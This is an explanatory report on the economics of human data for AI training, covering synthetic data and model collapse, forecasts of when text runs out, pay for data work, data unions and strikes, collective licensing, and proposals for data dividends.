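Early research suggested that training on synthetic data might ruin models, which would have kept the price of human data from falling. In 2024, Ilia Shumailov and colleagues described model collapse, in which each generation of models trains on the output of the one before and gets worse.

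For example, suppose a program estimates how much people's heights vary by measuring ten people. It generates ten heights that fit its estimate, makes a new estimate from those ten, and so on. The expected variance of ten heights around their own average is nine tenths of the true variance, so after 20 rounds the expected variance is 0.9²⁰, or 12 percent, of the original. Very tall and very short people disappear from the data first, and eventually everyone in it is about the same height. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) recounts a proof that the variance in such a loop shrinks to zero.

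The loop depends on developers throwing away the original measurements, which they have no reason to do. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) found that models don't collapse if synthetic data accumulates alongside the real data instead of replacing it. According to *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, other researchers object that this only delays collapse and that each generation may need fresh real data. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) still calls collapse inevitable for models trained only on synthetic data. Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that developers largely avoid collapse by filtering out bad text, removing duplicates, using several different models as teachers and mixing in human data.

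The price of human data depends partly on whether old data is enough. Developers already have copies of the old web and don't need to buy it again. If models need fresh human writing, someone could charge for it every year. Such writing may also become harder to find, because synthetic text spreads online and, as *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) notes, becomes indistinguishable from human writing. A platform that could prove its posts came from people might be able to charge extra.

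### How much human data can a developer leave out?

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion parameters, on different mixtures of natural and synthetic text. With large amounts of data, a mixture of one third rewritten text and two thirds natural web text reached the same performance five to ten times faster than web text alone. Rewritten text alone was no faster, and textbooks that a model wrote from scratch were clearly worse. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) found a lower best share of synthetic text, which rose from about 12.5 percent for a model with 3 billion parameters to 25 percent for one with 6 billion. Kang and colleagues found instead that high shares of synthetic text hurt larger models more. The two studies used different kinds of synthetic text, which may explain the disagreement, but in both, the best mixture was mostly human text.

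Companies seem to follow a similar approach. Web pages still make up the largest part of the 12.5 trillion tokens in *Motif 3* (2026), which also include synthetic questions and answers. Yandex rewrote about 30 percent of its collection of factual web pages and stopped there because of the cost. In a previous model, such additions made up 5 to 10 percent of the text in one stage of training. The leading developers keep their synthetic datasets private, so their shares of synthetic data could be quite different.

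Models can be trained with much less human text. *It's All Training* describes models trained on nearly 80 billion tokens of synthetic text generated mainly from 58,698 Wikipedia articles. One with 600 million parameters came within 5 points of a similar-sized Alibaba model on multiple-choice tests, after training on far less text, but did much worse on tests that require broad knowledge of the web. At Kandpal and Raffel's rates, paying people to write the source articles, which contain about 80 million tokens, would cost about $130,000, compared with about $130 million for the whole synthetic collection. Wikipedia's volunteers wrote the articles for free. The method also used a stronger model for sample answers, so its total human input is much larger than the articles.

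A small amount of human data can matter more than the rest. Ashok and May replaced human examples with synthetic ones in eight datasets while keeping the total number fixed. Replacing up to 90 percent usually did little harm, but replacing the final 10 percent hurt performance badly. Including 125 human examples in a set of 5,000 reliably improved models compared with training on synthetic examples alone. Those 125 would cost about $160 at $1.30 each, the price Banerjee and colleagues use. They are well worth buying, but $160 would pay one person for only about ten hours of work at $16 an hour.

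Banerjee and colleagues asked what a developer gets for a fixed budget. They trained three small models to give helpful answers and to summarise posts, using examples in which either a person or another model had picked the better of two responses. A synthetic example cost 1 to 2 cents. Most of the benefit from synthetic data came from the first $200 to $400 spent, and buying more helped little or even did harm. For helpfulness, human data overtook synthetic data only at $13,000, and only in two of the three models. For summaries, human data never caught up. The $13,000 bought 10,000 human examples at $1.30 each. To compete with $400 of synthetic data, the people who produced them would have had to accept 4 cents per example.

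Unlike Ashok and May, they found that mixing the two kinds of data didn't help. The tasks were different, and a model judged the results, which could favour text written by other models. In a small check, though, it agreed with two human judges about as often as they agreed with each other. Performance with synthetic data also reached a level that more spending didn't improve, so a developer that wants better performance may still pay for human data.

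Not all human data is good, either. Banerjee and colleagues also trained models on examples that used Reddit votes to measure the quality of comments, and every model became worse at giving helpful answers than it had been with no training. People vote for jokes as well as good advice. Careful judgements by paid annotators worked much better.

Speakers of smaller languages may keep an advantage over synthetic data for longer. *Better as Generators Than Classifiers* (2026) found that human and synthetic examples were about equally useful up to 100 examples, but human ones were more useful beyond that. With 400 examples, the gap was up to 10 percent for languages with little or moderate amounts of text online, and up to 5 percent for the largest languages.

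### When will the text run out?

In *Will we run out of data?* (2022), Villalobos, Ho and colleagues predicted that developers would use up high-quality text by 2024. They revised the forecast in 2024 because carefully filtered web pages had proved as good as books and scientific papers, and because developers can train models on the same text several times. In the revision, they estimated the usable stock of public human text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a range of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. They gave an 80 percent chance that developers would exhaust it between 2026 and 2032, most likely around 2028.

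The forecast starts from the largest training sets of 2024, about 10 trillion tokens, and assumes they grow 2.4-fold a year. That gives about 58 trillion in 2026 and 330 trillion in 2028. Developers that publish their figures report less than this. *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a pool of about 27 trillion different tokens, some of them synthetic, and Motif 3 used less than half as much. The leading companies may use more.

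Developers seem to be short of good text rather than data in general. Elon Musk has said that AI has exhausted all human data, and OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data", according to OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data*. Laguna's developers found that one of their models was training on the best parts of its data too many times, so they added rewritten versions. Yandex looked for web pages that would help its model answer factual questions and found that more than 60 percent were missing from its training data. It had never collected 41 percent of the pages, and its filters had removed another 24 percent.

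Even if public text runs out, most people's writing won't become valuable. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that people put 180 to 500 trillion tokens of text online in 2024, including private text, or 36,000 to 100,000 tokens for each of five billion internet users. Having a small model rewrite that much text per person costs between half a cent and 1.3 cents, so the average person's writing would be worth about a cent a year to a developer that considered rewritten text an equal substitute. Private messages might be worth more because they contain things the public web doesn't. But Villalobos and colleagues doubt that developers would use them at scale, because of legal problems and because competing platforms hold them.

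### What a generator cannot know

Synthetic data poses little threat to the advertising market. A shop might use thousands of invented shoppers to improve its predictions, but it can't learn from them who looked at its boots yesterday. Cheap synthetic text therefore doesn't reduce the $8.58 that advertisers stopped spending on each American who opted out of tracking. *Taxonomizing Synthetic Data for Law* (2026) notes that synthetic data may not help when the original records lack a characteristic of the people they describe, and that it can mislead when its assumptions go out of date.

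Some facts used in AI training exist only where somebody has recorded them. A model can't infer how a court ruled this morning, which is one reason newspapers can charge yearly fees for live access. A hospital's records show how real patients responded to a drug. Recordings of people folding laundry show movements that nobody bothers to write down, although a simulator might supply some of the practice a robot needs. Most sellers of such data are organisations. A displaced worker usually can't sell her old employer's records, but she could record herself folding laundry, as could almost anyone else.

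Expert judgement is the main thing individuals can still sell. When Yandex built a test of specialist knowledge, one expert wrote each question, a second answered it without seeing the first expert's answer, and a third settled disagreements. This process changed about 20 percent of the original answers. If experts need other experts to check their work, developers have good reason to keep paying people to check what models write.

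### Free data from conversations

Developers also get a lot of fresh human data without paying for it. Oderinwale and Kazlauskas describe free or subsidised services, including chatbots, whose terms let the company train models on what users type. Yandex's experts worked partly from anonymised questions people had asked its assistant. Barber and Denain report that Cursor, which makes a programming tool, can turn its users' work into training tasks.

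People's conversations with chatbots could compete directly with paid data work. A lawyer who corrects a chatbot's draft contract supplies much the same judgement that Mercor pays lawyers for, if the terms of service let the company use her corrections. She gets a better contract but isn't paid for the data. A company with millions of such conversations has little reason to buy more from individuals.

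But the developer often can't tell from a conversation whether the user was a lawyer or whether her correction was right, and many people give up when an answer is bad. Answers that a model wrote for earlier users can also teach a new model bad habits. Yandex experimented with reusing questions and answers from its search engine, where replies about someone's age always included a date of birth. A model trained on them may give a birth year when asked for an age. A paid expert can notice such mistakes and explain them.

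### Lower pay and bigger budgets

Pay for simpler data work already seems to be falling. For example, Mercor replaced a project that paid $21 an hour with one that paid $16. Synthetic data isn't necessarily the cause, since a large supply of unemployed workers would have the same effect. But Lambert writes in his textbook that synthetic data has largely replaced example answers written by people, because strong models now write better ones than most people can provide in large quantities. He also reports that models judge which of two answers is better about as well as people do in academic studies, but that the leading developers still treat their human judgements as an advantage over competitors. One of Barber and Denain's interviewees thought that demand for maths tasks might be shrinking too.

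Meanwhile, developers are spending far more on complicated tasks. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report in The Information that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion in a year on reinforcement learning environments. Their interviewees mostly put the price of a task at $200 to $2,000, and two said that exclusive rights cost four to five times as much as non-exclusive ones.

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025) explain in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* why a developer would pay so much. If a model makes 64 attempts at a task, each half a million tokens long, and computing costs $15 per million tokens, using the task once costs $480 and using it five times costs $2,400. If a badly designed task wastes a quarter of that, the developer loses $600, so it could reasonably pay up to $600 more for a good one. Their company sells these tasks, but the argument doesn't depend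 on that. It implies that human data is a complement to computing power, which developers are buying a lot of. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. That rate comes to nearly $40 billion a year, and the $1 billion Anthropic had discussed for a whole year is about 2.5 percent of it.

The price of a simple label can fall while total spending on human data rises. An American worker with a lasting loss of $6,400 a year would need to sell 4 to 32 tasks a year at $200 to $2,000 each to make up for it, if she received the full price. She would probably receive less, because the price also has to cover engineering, quality control and the seller's profit. One founder told Barber and Denain that "finding the experts isn't that hard", but that managing them and checking their work is. The checks include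 making sure that contractors aren't secretly having a model do the work. If supervisors are scarcer than experts, much of the extra money will go to the firms that employ the supervisors. Erdil and colleagues expect developers to move from large numbers of low-paid contractors to full-time specialists who spend months on a set of tasks, which would leave fewer openings for a laid-off secretary.

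## Could a data union bargain for higher payments?

A buyer that deals with people one at a time can turn down any one of them and lose almost nothing. A data union would negotiate for all its members at once, so a buyer that refused its terms would lose access to all their data.

*Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (Arrieta Ibarra, Goff, Jaron Lanier and two colleagues, 2018) argues for data unions. It argues that companies treat data as capital, a by-product of people's use of free services that belongs to whoever collects it, and that they should treat it as labour, which people produce and should be paid for. In its account, the capital view leaves displaced workers with a universal basic income or whatever jobs AI can't do, while the labour view would create a new class of "data jobs".

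They also expect data to be better when companies pay for it. A professional translator has little reason to correct a free translation program's mistakes, so the company that runs it gets corrections from people who know less. Companies that don't pay for data mostly learn how people shop and relax, because people who know how to do a job expect a wage for showing how. The growth of data work since 2018 suggests they were right about this.

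### Why buyers can pay so little

Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues blame the lack of payment partly on habit, since people got used to free services in the early days of the web, and partly on the monopsony power of large buyers. In the standard theory, a buyer with this power pays a wage of

w = v × e/(1 + e)

where v is what one more hour of work is worth to the buyer. The elasticity of labour supply, e, is the percentage by which the amount of work on offer rises when pay rises by 1 percent. If e is small, few people leave when pay is low, so the buyer has little reason to raise it.

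*Monopsony in Online Labor Markets* (Dube, Jacobs and colleagues, 2020) measured e on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks such as labelling pictures. It used a large set of task listings and five experiments that had varied pay at random. Both methods gave an elasticity of around 0.1, so a requester who cut pay by 10 percent would lose only about 1 percent of the work. The formula then gives a wage of one eleventh of v, or 10 cents for a task worth $1.10 to the requester.

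That is what a requester would pay if it used its power fully. Many requesters probably just choose a round number. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues, who cite an early version of this research, reason that Facebook and Google must have even more power than a small requester. They also estimate even lower elasticities for a Microsoft programme that gives people loyalty points for Bing searches. People mostly search because they want to find something, so it isn't surprising they hardly respond to points.

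Ending monopsony would raise pay to v at most. That could be a big raise for data workers, but it would do almost nothing for people who post online. On the imaginary social network with 100 million users, one user's posts add less than a tenth of a cent a year in value for the buyer. A union could help these users only by bargaining over the combined value of everyone's data.

### What a union could claim

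In the coffee machine example, the records of 100 households are worth $990 to the company, but each household's records add only 10 cents to the value of the other 99. If the company paid each household separately, they would get $9.90 in total. If all 100 belong to a union that threatens to withhold all their records, the company stands to lose $990 and could pay up to that much. If the two sides split the gain equally, each household gets $4.95, about 50 times what it would get if paid separately.

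A union with fewer members is much weaker. If m of n households withhold their records, the company loses

V(n) − V(n − m)

where V is the value of the records of a given number of households.

| Households that withhold their records | Company's loss | Loss per withholding household |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.10 | $0.10 |
| 50 | $9.71 | $0.19 |
| 90 | $81 | $0.90 |
| 99 | $490 | $4.95 |
| 100 | $990 | $9.90 |

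A union of half the households can threaten to take away only 1 percent of the value, because the other half's records contain nearly the same information. Two rival unions with 50 members each are in the same position, since the company can settle with one and ignore the other.

Households would also be tempted to break a full strike. The first to go back would supply information worth $500, so the company could offer that household far more than the $9.90 it could hope to get through the union. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues suggest that the union should control access to its members' data, so that nobody could break a strike alone. They also think friends on a social network would pressure each other not to give in.

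Substitutes lower the maximum payment further. If the company could learn just as much from a $200 survey, even a union of all 100 households couldn't get more than $2 per household. People who write everyday English already face this problem, because a small model can rewrite ten years of one person's posts for about 7 cents.

A strike is weaker still if the company already has a copy of the data. Jonker (2024), in *Is Data Labor?*, points out that some strikes would work only if people could make companies delete old data, as European law partly allows, and regulators stopped companies from using models trained on it. Without such rules, a union can withhold only new data. Losing new data could matter a lot to an advertiser who wants to know what people looked at yesterday, but much less to a developer that copied the web years ago.

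These limits are severe for the imaginary social network, which an AI developer pays $60 million a year for its posts. Suppose 30 million of its 100 million users delete everything, and the developer deletes its copies too. Even if the model's performance depends on data as strongly as in the more generous case earlier (a power law with an exponent of 0.3), the posts lose only about $27,000 of their yearly value, or about a tenth of a cent per striker.

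Users could threaten to leave a platform altogether, which would be a stronger threat than withholding their data. But even if a displaced worker received all of the about $290 that Meta earns from an American each year, it would cover less than 5 percent of her lasting loss. To get that much, she and everyone she knows would have to be ready to give up Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp.

Small groups, such as patients with a rare disease, have the best prospects if they can sign up nearly everyone who has their kind of data. Jia and colleagues imagine unions that form around a particular AI task instead of an existing community. A buyer would then bargain with the people whose data it needs most, but the union might have to dissolve once the model had learned the task.

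### Data strikes in simulation

*Data Strikes* (Vincent, Hecht and Sen, 2019) simulated strikes against a film recommender, using a million ratings by 6,040 people. The study removed the ratings of randomly chosen strikers and retrained the recommender. Strikers could still use it, but it ranked films for them by average rating rather than by their own tastes. In a boycott, people also stopped using it. The study then measured the share of the films people liked that ranked at the top of their lists.

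With everyone's data, the share was 77.4 percent. A boycott by 30 percent of users cut it to 53.9 percent, while a strike by 30 percent cut it only to 76.7 percent. But that small drop was half of the gain from personalisation, which beat ranking films by average rating by only 1.4 percentage points. With 37.5 percent of users on strike, the recommender did no better than a method from 1999. Vincent and colleagues argue that such small differences can be worth a lot of money, and cite an estimate that personalisation is worth $1 billion to Netflix.

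They repeated the test with 20 million ratings:

| Benefit of personalisation lost in a 30 percent strike | 1 million ratings | 20 million ratings |
|---|---|---|
| All users | 50.2% | 37.0% |
| Users who didn't strike | 25.4% | 4.2% |

In the larger dataset, most of the damage was to the strikers' own recommendations. 77 percent of users would have had to strike to hurt non-strikers as much as in the smaller dataset. Commercial platforms have far more than 20 million data points, so non-strikers there would presumably notice even less.

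When people with similar tastes went on strike, recommendations worsened more for others like them than for everyone else. When half of the women withheld their ratings, recommendations for the other women worsened about four times as much as recommendations for men. For horror fans, the ratio was about seven. A union of horror fans could therefore make a service noticeably worse for other horror fans, who might move to a competitor.

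Vincent and colleagues consider a 30 percent strike realistic because surveys found that 28 to 35 percent of consumers had boycotted or deliberately bought something for political reasons. But doing this at some point is very different from all joining the same strike. At Netflix, 30 percent would have been about 55 million subscribers, according to Quartz's *Is it time for Netflix subscribers to go on strike*.

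Users have staged protests against online platforms. *Why Facebook users’ “strikes” don’t work (and how can we fix them)?* (2018) mentions a 2009 strike over the terms of service of Tuenti, a Spanish social network, and a 2015 revolt on Reddit over the dismissal of an employee. A later campaign against Facebook called for changes including monthly audits and a higher minimum age. People may be more willing to protest over a principle than over a few dollars a year.

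### Helping a rival, or steering the algorithm

Users could give their data to a competitor instead of withholding it. In *Can “Conscious Data Contribution” Help Users to Exert “Data Leverage”* (Vincent and Hecht, 2021), a small company started with no data and competed with a large one on four tasks: recommending films, recommending Pinterest images, classifying pictures, and classifying text. When 20 percent of users gave it their data, the small company got at least 80 percent of the way to the best possible performance. In some cases, 5 percent of users got it halfway.

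This works because the first data a company gets is worth the most, which is also why strikes don't work. The small company gains far more from the data than the large one would lose. A union could use that as a threat against the large company or ask the small one for money. However, the small company would need much less from the next group of users, and the simulation doesn't show that it could afford to pay the first group.

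A group can also steer a system by changing the data its members provide. According to *Test-Time Collective Action* (2026), Hardt and colleagues showed in 2023 how even a small coordinated group can do this by planting or erasing a signal in its data. For example, fans might all place an artist's song at a certain point in their playlists so that a music service recommends it more often. *Sync or Sink* (2025) found that such efforts work less well when members don't follow the plan accurately, so organisers may sometimes do better to coordinate a small group well than to recruit more people.

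Such groups can get a system to do what they want but may still be unable to make its owner pay them. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) found that coordinated playlist changes barely affected a music recommender's overall performance. Participants' own recommendations stayed just as good, so the tactic is easy to keep up, but the company has little reason to negotiate.

One campaign did aim directly at pay. DoorDash delivery drivers organised under the slogan #DeclineNow to reject low-paying orders so that the company's algorithm would offer more. They had an advantage that people who supply data usually lack, because DoorDash needs a driver for every new order, while a company can often keep using data it has already collected.

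### What organisations have achieved

*Data Cooperatives* (2025) distinguishes data unions, which bargain with outside companies, from data cooperatives, whose members govern their shared data. Neither necessarily pays its members, and *From Data Leverage to Data Co-Ops* (2022) describes membership dues as the simplest way to fund a cooperative. If a cooperative cost a dollar per member per year to run, that would be more than three times the 32 cents each weekly Reddit user would get from an equal split of the site's licensing revenue.

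People have tried many versions of the idea. Jonker mentions a data union founded in the Netherlands in 2018. Andrew Yang, a former presidential candidate, launched the Data Dividend Project in 2020 to press technology companies for payment under California's privacy law. Swash, a browser extension built on technology from the data-trading network Streamr, offers people cryptocurrency for their browsing records. Driver's Seat, an American cooperative, pooled ride-hailing drivers' records so they could compare their pay and sell findings from the data to city planners. MIDATA, a Swiss health cooperative, lets members choose which research projects may use their records but doesn't pay them. In 2025, Brazil's state data company announced a pilot of accounts that would let people sell their data.

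In 2024, the start-up Vana formed a group of about 140,000 Reddit users who pooled their posts and histories to sell for AI training. Reddit objected that Vana was exploiting its tool for exporting data. The group's members make up less than 0.03 percent of Reddit's weekly users, so a developer could easily do without them. If Reddit's current licensing revenue were shared equally among users, the group would get only about $45,000 a year to divide.

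Publishers have a stronger bargaining position because each already controls a large collection of content. In September 2025, Reddit, Yahoo, Medium and others backed Really Simple Licensing, which lets publishers set terms for AI companies through a clearing house. It is modelled on ASCAP and BMI, the American organisations that collect royalties for songwriters. But CJR reported that a month later, no major AI company had committed to honouring it.

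Another collective, the non-profit Internet Licensing Collective, offers AI companies a single licence covering more than 3,000 media brands and publishers, according to 久遠 (2026), *非営利のAIライセンス組織「ILC」が正式発足、初のパートナーに米ヤフー*. Yahoo became its first licensee in November 2026, for an AI tool that answers questions. The payments depend on how much of a publisher's content the tool uses and whether it credits the publisher, according to an excerpt in Deck (2026), *Yahoo becomes first licensee of “Spotify-like” collective AI content licensing model*. A publisher might get less if the tool only used its article to check a fact. Paying by use avoids having to measure what each text contributed to a model's training, but it rewards articles that help answer the questions people ask now, so an old blog post might never earn anything.

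The consultancy Mather Economics estimates that collective licensing could be worth 15 to 35 percent of AI companies' revenue. A developer with $50 billion in annual revenue would then pay $7.5 billion to $17.5 billion a year. That would give a million professional writers $7,500 to $17,500 each, more than the lasting loss of a displaced American worker, or five billion internet users $1.50 to $3.50 each. The estimate looks very optimistic because the only known licensee is Yahoo, itself a publisher that supports licensing. Publishers could also keep the money, as most have done so far.

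Ordinary trade unions have won more definite terms. Le Monde's journalists get a quarter of its AI licensing revenue. The agreement that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike bars studios from using AI-generated text to reduce a writer's credit or pay and from requiring writers to use AI, according to *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech* (2026). Actors won the right to consent and be compensated when studios make digital replicas of them. But *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) notes that the writers' agreement didn't settle whether studios may train models on writers' scripts.

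In June 2026, members of the actors' union SAG-AFTRA approved a new four-year contract without a strike. The union's leaders say it protects members against synthetic performers made with AI (Dalton 2026, *Actors’ union approves 4-year contract with studios and streamers*). Such protection could be worth much more to an actor than a data payment, because it helps her keep her wage.

These unions are strong because they can withhold work that studios and newspapers need next month, which someone who has already lost her job can't do. Her former colleagues could still bargain for a share of what the company earns from her old work, but they may prefer to use their bargaining power to keep their own jobs.

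### Is supplying data really work?

Jonker examines whether supplying data counts as labour. We think of work as something that takes effort, has priority over leisure and deserves pay. A professional video game player can therefore refuse to come to dinner because she is busy practising a move, but an investment analyst making the same move to relax can't reasonably do so. A professor who types a query into a search engine is working for the university, but few people would say she is also working for the search engine.

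On this everyday view, most users haven't earned a wage for their data. But Jonker argues that labour law exists largely because individual workers have little bargaining power. Most people need a steady income, an employer can usually replace any one of them, and the terms of a job leave the employer a lot of discretion. Internet users are in a similar position, so they may need similar protections, including unions and the ability to strike, even if scrolling isn't work.

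Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues support data unions, as does Jonker, but they disagree about how much competition between companies would help. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues hope that companies such as Microsoft, where two of them worked, might pay for data in order to catch up with Facebook and Google. Jonker doubts that more competition would help much, because even a small platform can do without any one user. The coffee machine example supports Jonker once the competitors have enough data, but a company with very little data would still gain from paying for more.

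### Should people sell their data at all?

Another objection is that privacy is a right that people shouldn't be able to sell, just as they can't sell their vote. European data protection law partly takes this view, since it gives people rights over their data that they can't sign away. Jonker sees a practical reason for such limits. If people simply owned their data, most would sell it or give it away and end up roughly where they are now. People who have just lost their jobs would be especially likely to sell.

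Supporters of data unions can reply that companies already get the data without paying, so refusing payment doesn't protect anyone's privacy. A union could also bargain for limits on how companies use the data and insist on the same price for everyone. This is a good answer for members, but it doesn't help nonmembers whose lives the members' data also reveals. A union paid for each record it supplies might have a reason to recruit people who would otherwise have kept their data private.

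Competition law is a more immediate obstacle. If independent sellers agree on a price, regulators may treat them as a cartel, and the exemptions that let employees bargain together may not cover people who supply data. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) therefore asks competition authorities to clarify the law or create a "safe harbor" for groups that bargain over information.

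They argue that competition fails when the product is information. Copying it costs almost nothing, so competing sellers drive its price towards zero, and nobody can earn back the cost of producing it. Governments have long dealt with this by restricting competition, for example through copyright and patents, or by paying for research themselves. Vincent, Prewitt and Li expect AI to weaken such protections by making it easier to extract what is useful from a text without copying it. They fear that only companies large enough to exploit information themselves would then have much reason to produce it.

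This is a strong argument for collective bargaining by reporters and researchers, who might stop producing new information if they couldn't make a living from it. It applies less well to people who would write their posts and search for boots even if nobody paid them. For them, the case for a union is about fairness. A competition authority would have to weigh that against the higher costs for small AI developers, which would find it harder to afford licences than the companies that already have the data.

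## How much could a data dividend pay each person?

A data dividend is a regular payment to the public, justified by the use of its data. A government funds it by taxing the companies that use the data, or by owning part of them. Everyone usually gets the same amount, so nobody has to work out what one person's posts are worth. Companies owe the tax whether or not anyone threatens to withhold data, so people don't have to organise a strike.

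The usual model for a data dividend is Alaska, which invests part of its oil revenue through a fund and pays residents a yearly dividend of about $1,500 each, according to Kozlowska's *How much is your data worth?* In Forbes' *California Wants To Copy Alaska And Pay People A ‘Data Dividend’*, the economist Ioana Marinescu explains that all Alaskans get the same amount because the oil belongs equally to all of them, whereas people may ask whether their data is worth more than someone else's.

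Alaska's payments are large partly because few people share the oil money. The state has about 740,000 residents, so paying each resident $1,500 costs roughly $1.1 billion a year. Paying the same amount to 340 million Americans would cost $510 billion.

### From a tax to a payment

Each person receives

(R × s)/N

where R is the revenue that the government taxes, s is the share of it credited to data, and N is the number of recipients.

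In 2018, Facebook co-founder Chris Hughes proposed a 5 percent tax on the gross revenue of companies that use consumer data, including technology platforms, banks and retailers. Hughes expected it to raise at least $100 billion a year, or about $400 for every American adult. R is therefore about $2 trillion, s is 5 percent and N is 250 million. Hughes chose the 5 percent rate without measuring what data contributes, and a 10 percent tax would give each adult $800 for the same data.

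The plan depends on taxing far more than advertising. Kozlowska cites a calculation that all American digital advertising revenue at the time came to about $35 a month per adult, or $420 a year. A tax on advertising alone would have had to take nearly all of that revenue to pay each adult $400. But a broader tax makes it harder to decide which companies owe it. The Niskanen Center, a think tank, objected that "data" is hard to define in law. A bakery that keeps a list of its customers' birthdays uses personal data too, and somebody would have to decide whether it uses enough to be taxed.

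Hughes argued that a data fund could pay out all its revenue every year because data, unlike oil, doesn't run out. The first payments would be much smaller if the government instead saved the first $100 billion and paid out only the interest. At 4 percent interest, each adult would get $16.

### What became of the early plans

The idea of sharing data revenue among people threatened by automation predates Hughes's plan. The Vindicator's *Robots are job killers*, a 2016 opinion article, proposed a "Data Mining Royalty Fund" modelled on Alaska's. The fund would have covered data sold to advertisers at first, and later facial expressions and other biometric data.

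When Gavin Newsom promised Californians a data dividend in 2019, the law firm Akin Gump warned businesses that legislators might apply it to every company covered by the state's new privacy law. Newsom told his staff to draft a proposal but had released no details when CalMatters examined the idea in *How much is my data worth?* California has never paid a data dividend, and Congress never adopted Hughes's tax.

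A 2019 bill from Senators Mark Warner and Josh Hawley would have required the Securities and Exchange Commission to develop a way of calculating what user data is worth to services with more than 100 million users. That might have helped to set s, but the bill didn't pass, and it wouldn't have paid users anything.

The most detailed response to Newsom's speech came from the Berggruen Institute, a think tank in Los Angeles. Its *A Data Dividend that Works* accepts that the public should share in the wealth its data creates, but treats data as a collective resource because AI learns from many people's records together. It therefore proposes taxing companies that depend heavily on data to pay for public goods such as education and broadband. The related *Data Dividends Working Paper* describes a Data Relations Board that would advise the state and look into further steps, including union-like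 organisations for people who contribute data.

The plan uses a company's number of users as a rough measure of how much it depends on data. This is much easier than valuing each record, but it works better for social networks than for AI developers. A developer that trained on 500 million people's writing but has 5 million customers would pay a hundredth as much as a social network with 500 million users.

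The Berggruen plan wouldn't send anyone a cheque, so the data income per person would be zero. A laid-off secretary might get a free training course, which could be worth more to her than $400, but she couldn't pay her rent with it. California hasn't adopted this plan either. Nicholas Vincent, who worked on it, still thinks its reasoning holds up well, and recommends spending the money broadly until there are better ways to value data.

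### AI dividends

Senator Bernie Sanders's bill of June 2026 would pay more than most of the earlier plans. It would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of the largest American AI companies, which would pay by giving shares to a public fund. Fortune (2026) reports that the tax would cover AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales. Companies with other businesses would have to split off their AI operations so that the public got a stake in those operations.

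*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders) puts the fund's value at $7 trillion. Paying out 5 percent a year would distribute $350 billion, or about $1,030 for each of 340 million Americans. This is 16 percent of the $6,400 a year that a displaced worker on median pay loses in the long run. But children would be paid too, so a household of two adults and two children would get about $4,100, nearly two thirds of that worker's loss.

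Payments to the public would shrink if the companies lost value, although the press release says that the companies, not the federal government, would bear the losses. If share prices halved, a 5 percent payout would fall to about $515 per person. The cash for payments would have to come from company dividends or from selling some of the fund's shares. If the fund sold 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, half would be gone in less than 14 years.

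Sanders justifies the bill partly by saying that AI rests on "the collective knowledge of humanity". James Talarico, the Democratic nominee for the Senate in Texas, made a similar argument for an AI dividend paid from company profits. If the companies use people's "collective intellectual property", he said, "then we want our royalty checks" (Knight, 2026, *Texas Senate Nominee James Talarico Puts an “AI Dividend” at the Center*).

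These arguments support paying people, but they don't determine how much. The value of Sanders's fund depends on what investors expect AI companies to earn, and those earnings depend on the companies' computers, engineers and market power as well as on data. If investors valued the companies twice as highly, the payment would double even if nobody supplied more data. The $1,030 would measure the value of people's data only if data accounted for half of the companies' value, which nobody has shown.

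The payments would also go only to Americans, although people all over the world wrote the text that AI companies use. Divided among 8.2 billion people, $350 billion would come to about $43 each. That is 7 percent of the $600 a year that the Philippine call centre worker would lose in the long run.

### The $20,000 family

The best-known large estimate, about $20,000 a year for a family of four, comes from the book *Radical Markets* (2018), in which Eric Posner and Glen Weyl argue that data unions should win wages for people who supply data. Jaron Lanier used the same figure in a 2019 newspaper article. Technology Liberation Front (2019), a blog that opposes technology regulation, calculated that $20,000 a year would pay each family member about $11 for every hour on social media.

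The estimate rests on three assumptions:

- Over twenty years, AI that doesn't pay people for data grows to 10 percent of the economy.
- Labour's fair share of that income is two thirds, as in the rest of the economy.
- Paying people for data makes this part of the economy produce 30 percent more.

The people who supply data would then receive

10% × 1.3 × ⅔ = 8.7%

of the economy's original output. In 2018, that was about $5,400 per American, or $21,700 for a family of four. About 3 of the 8.7 percentage points are extra output, and the rest would come from the companies' owners.

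The first assumption has held up well, and Posner and Weyl may have been too cautious about how fast AI would grow. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a model in which the AI sector grows from about 3 percent of the American economy in 2026 to 8 percent by 2030.

The second looks too generous. American workers now receive about 54 cents of every extra dollar of output, according to S&P Global (2026), and AI needs an unusual amount of expensive equipment. The calculation also gives labour's entire share to people who supply data, which leaves nothing for the engineers who build the models.

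The 30 percent increase in output is the hardest figure to check. Posner and Weyl base it on the productivity gains that came with fairer treatment of workers in the early twentieth century. Paid experts produce better training data than most people supply for free, but that doesn't show that paying everyone would raise the whole sector's output by 30 percent.

The table shows how the estimate changes with these assumptions. It uses an American economy of $32 trillion in 2026. The last row counts only AI developers' sales, assumed to be $100 billion a year.

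| Assumptions | Per person per year | Family of four |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate, 2018 economy | $5,400 | $21,700 |
| Original assumptions, 2026 economy | $8,200 | $32,600 |
| AI is 3 percent of the economy, other assumptions unchanged | $2,400 | $9,800 |
| AI is 3 percent, labour gets 54 percent, no extra output | $1,500 | $6,100 |
| AI is 8 percent, labour gets 54 percent, no extra output | $4,100 | $16,300 |
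| AI sales of $100 billion, labour gets 54 percent, no extra output | $160 | $640 |

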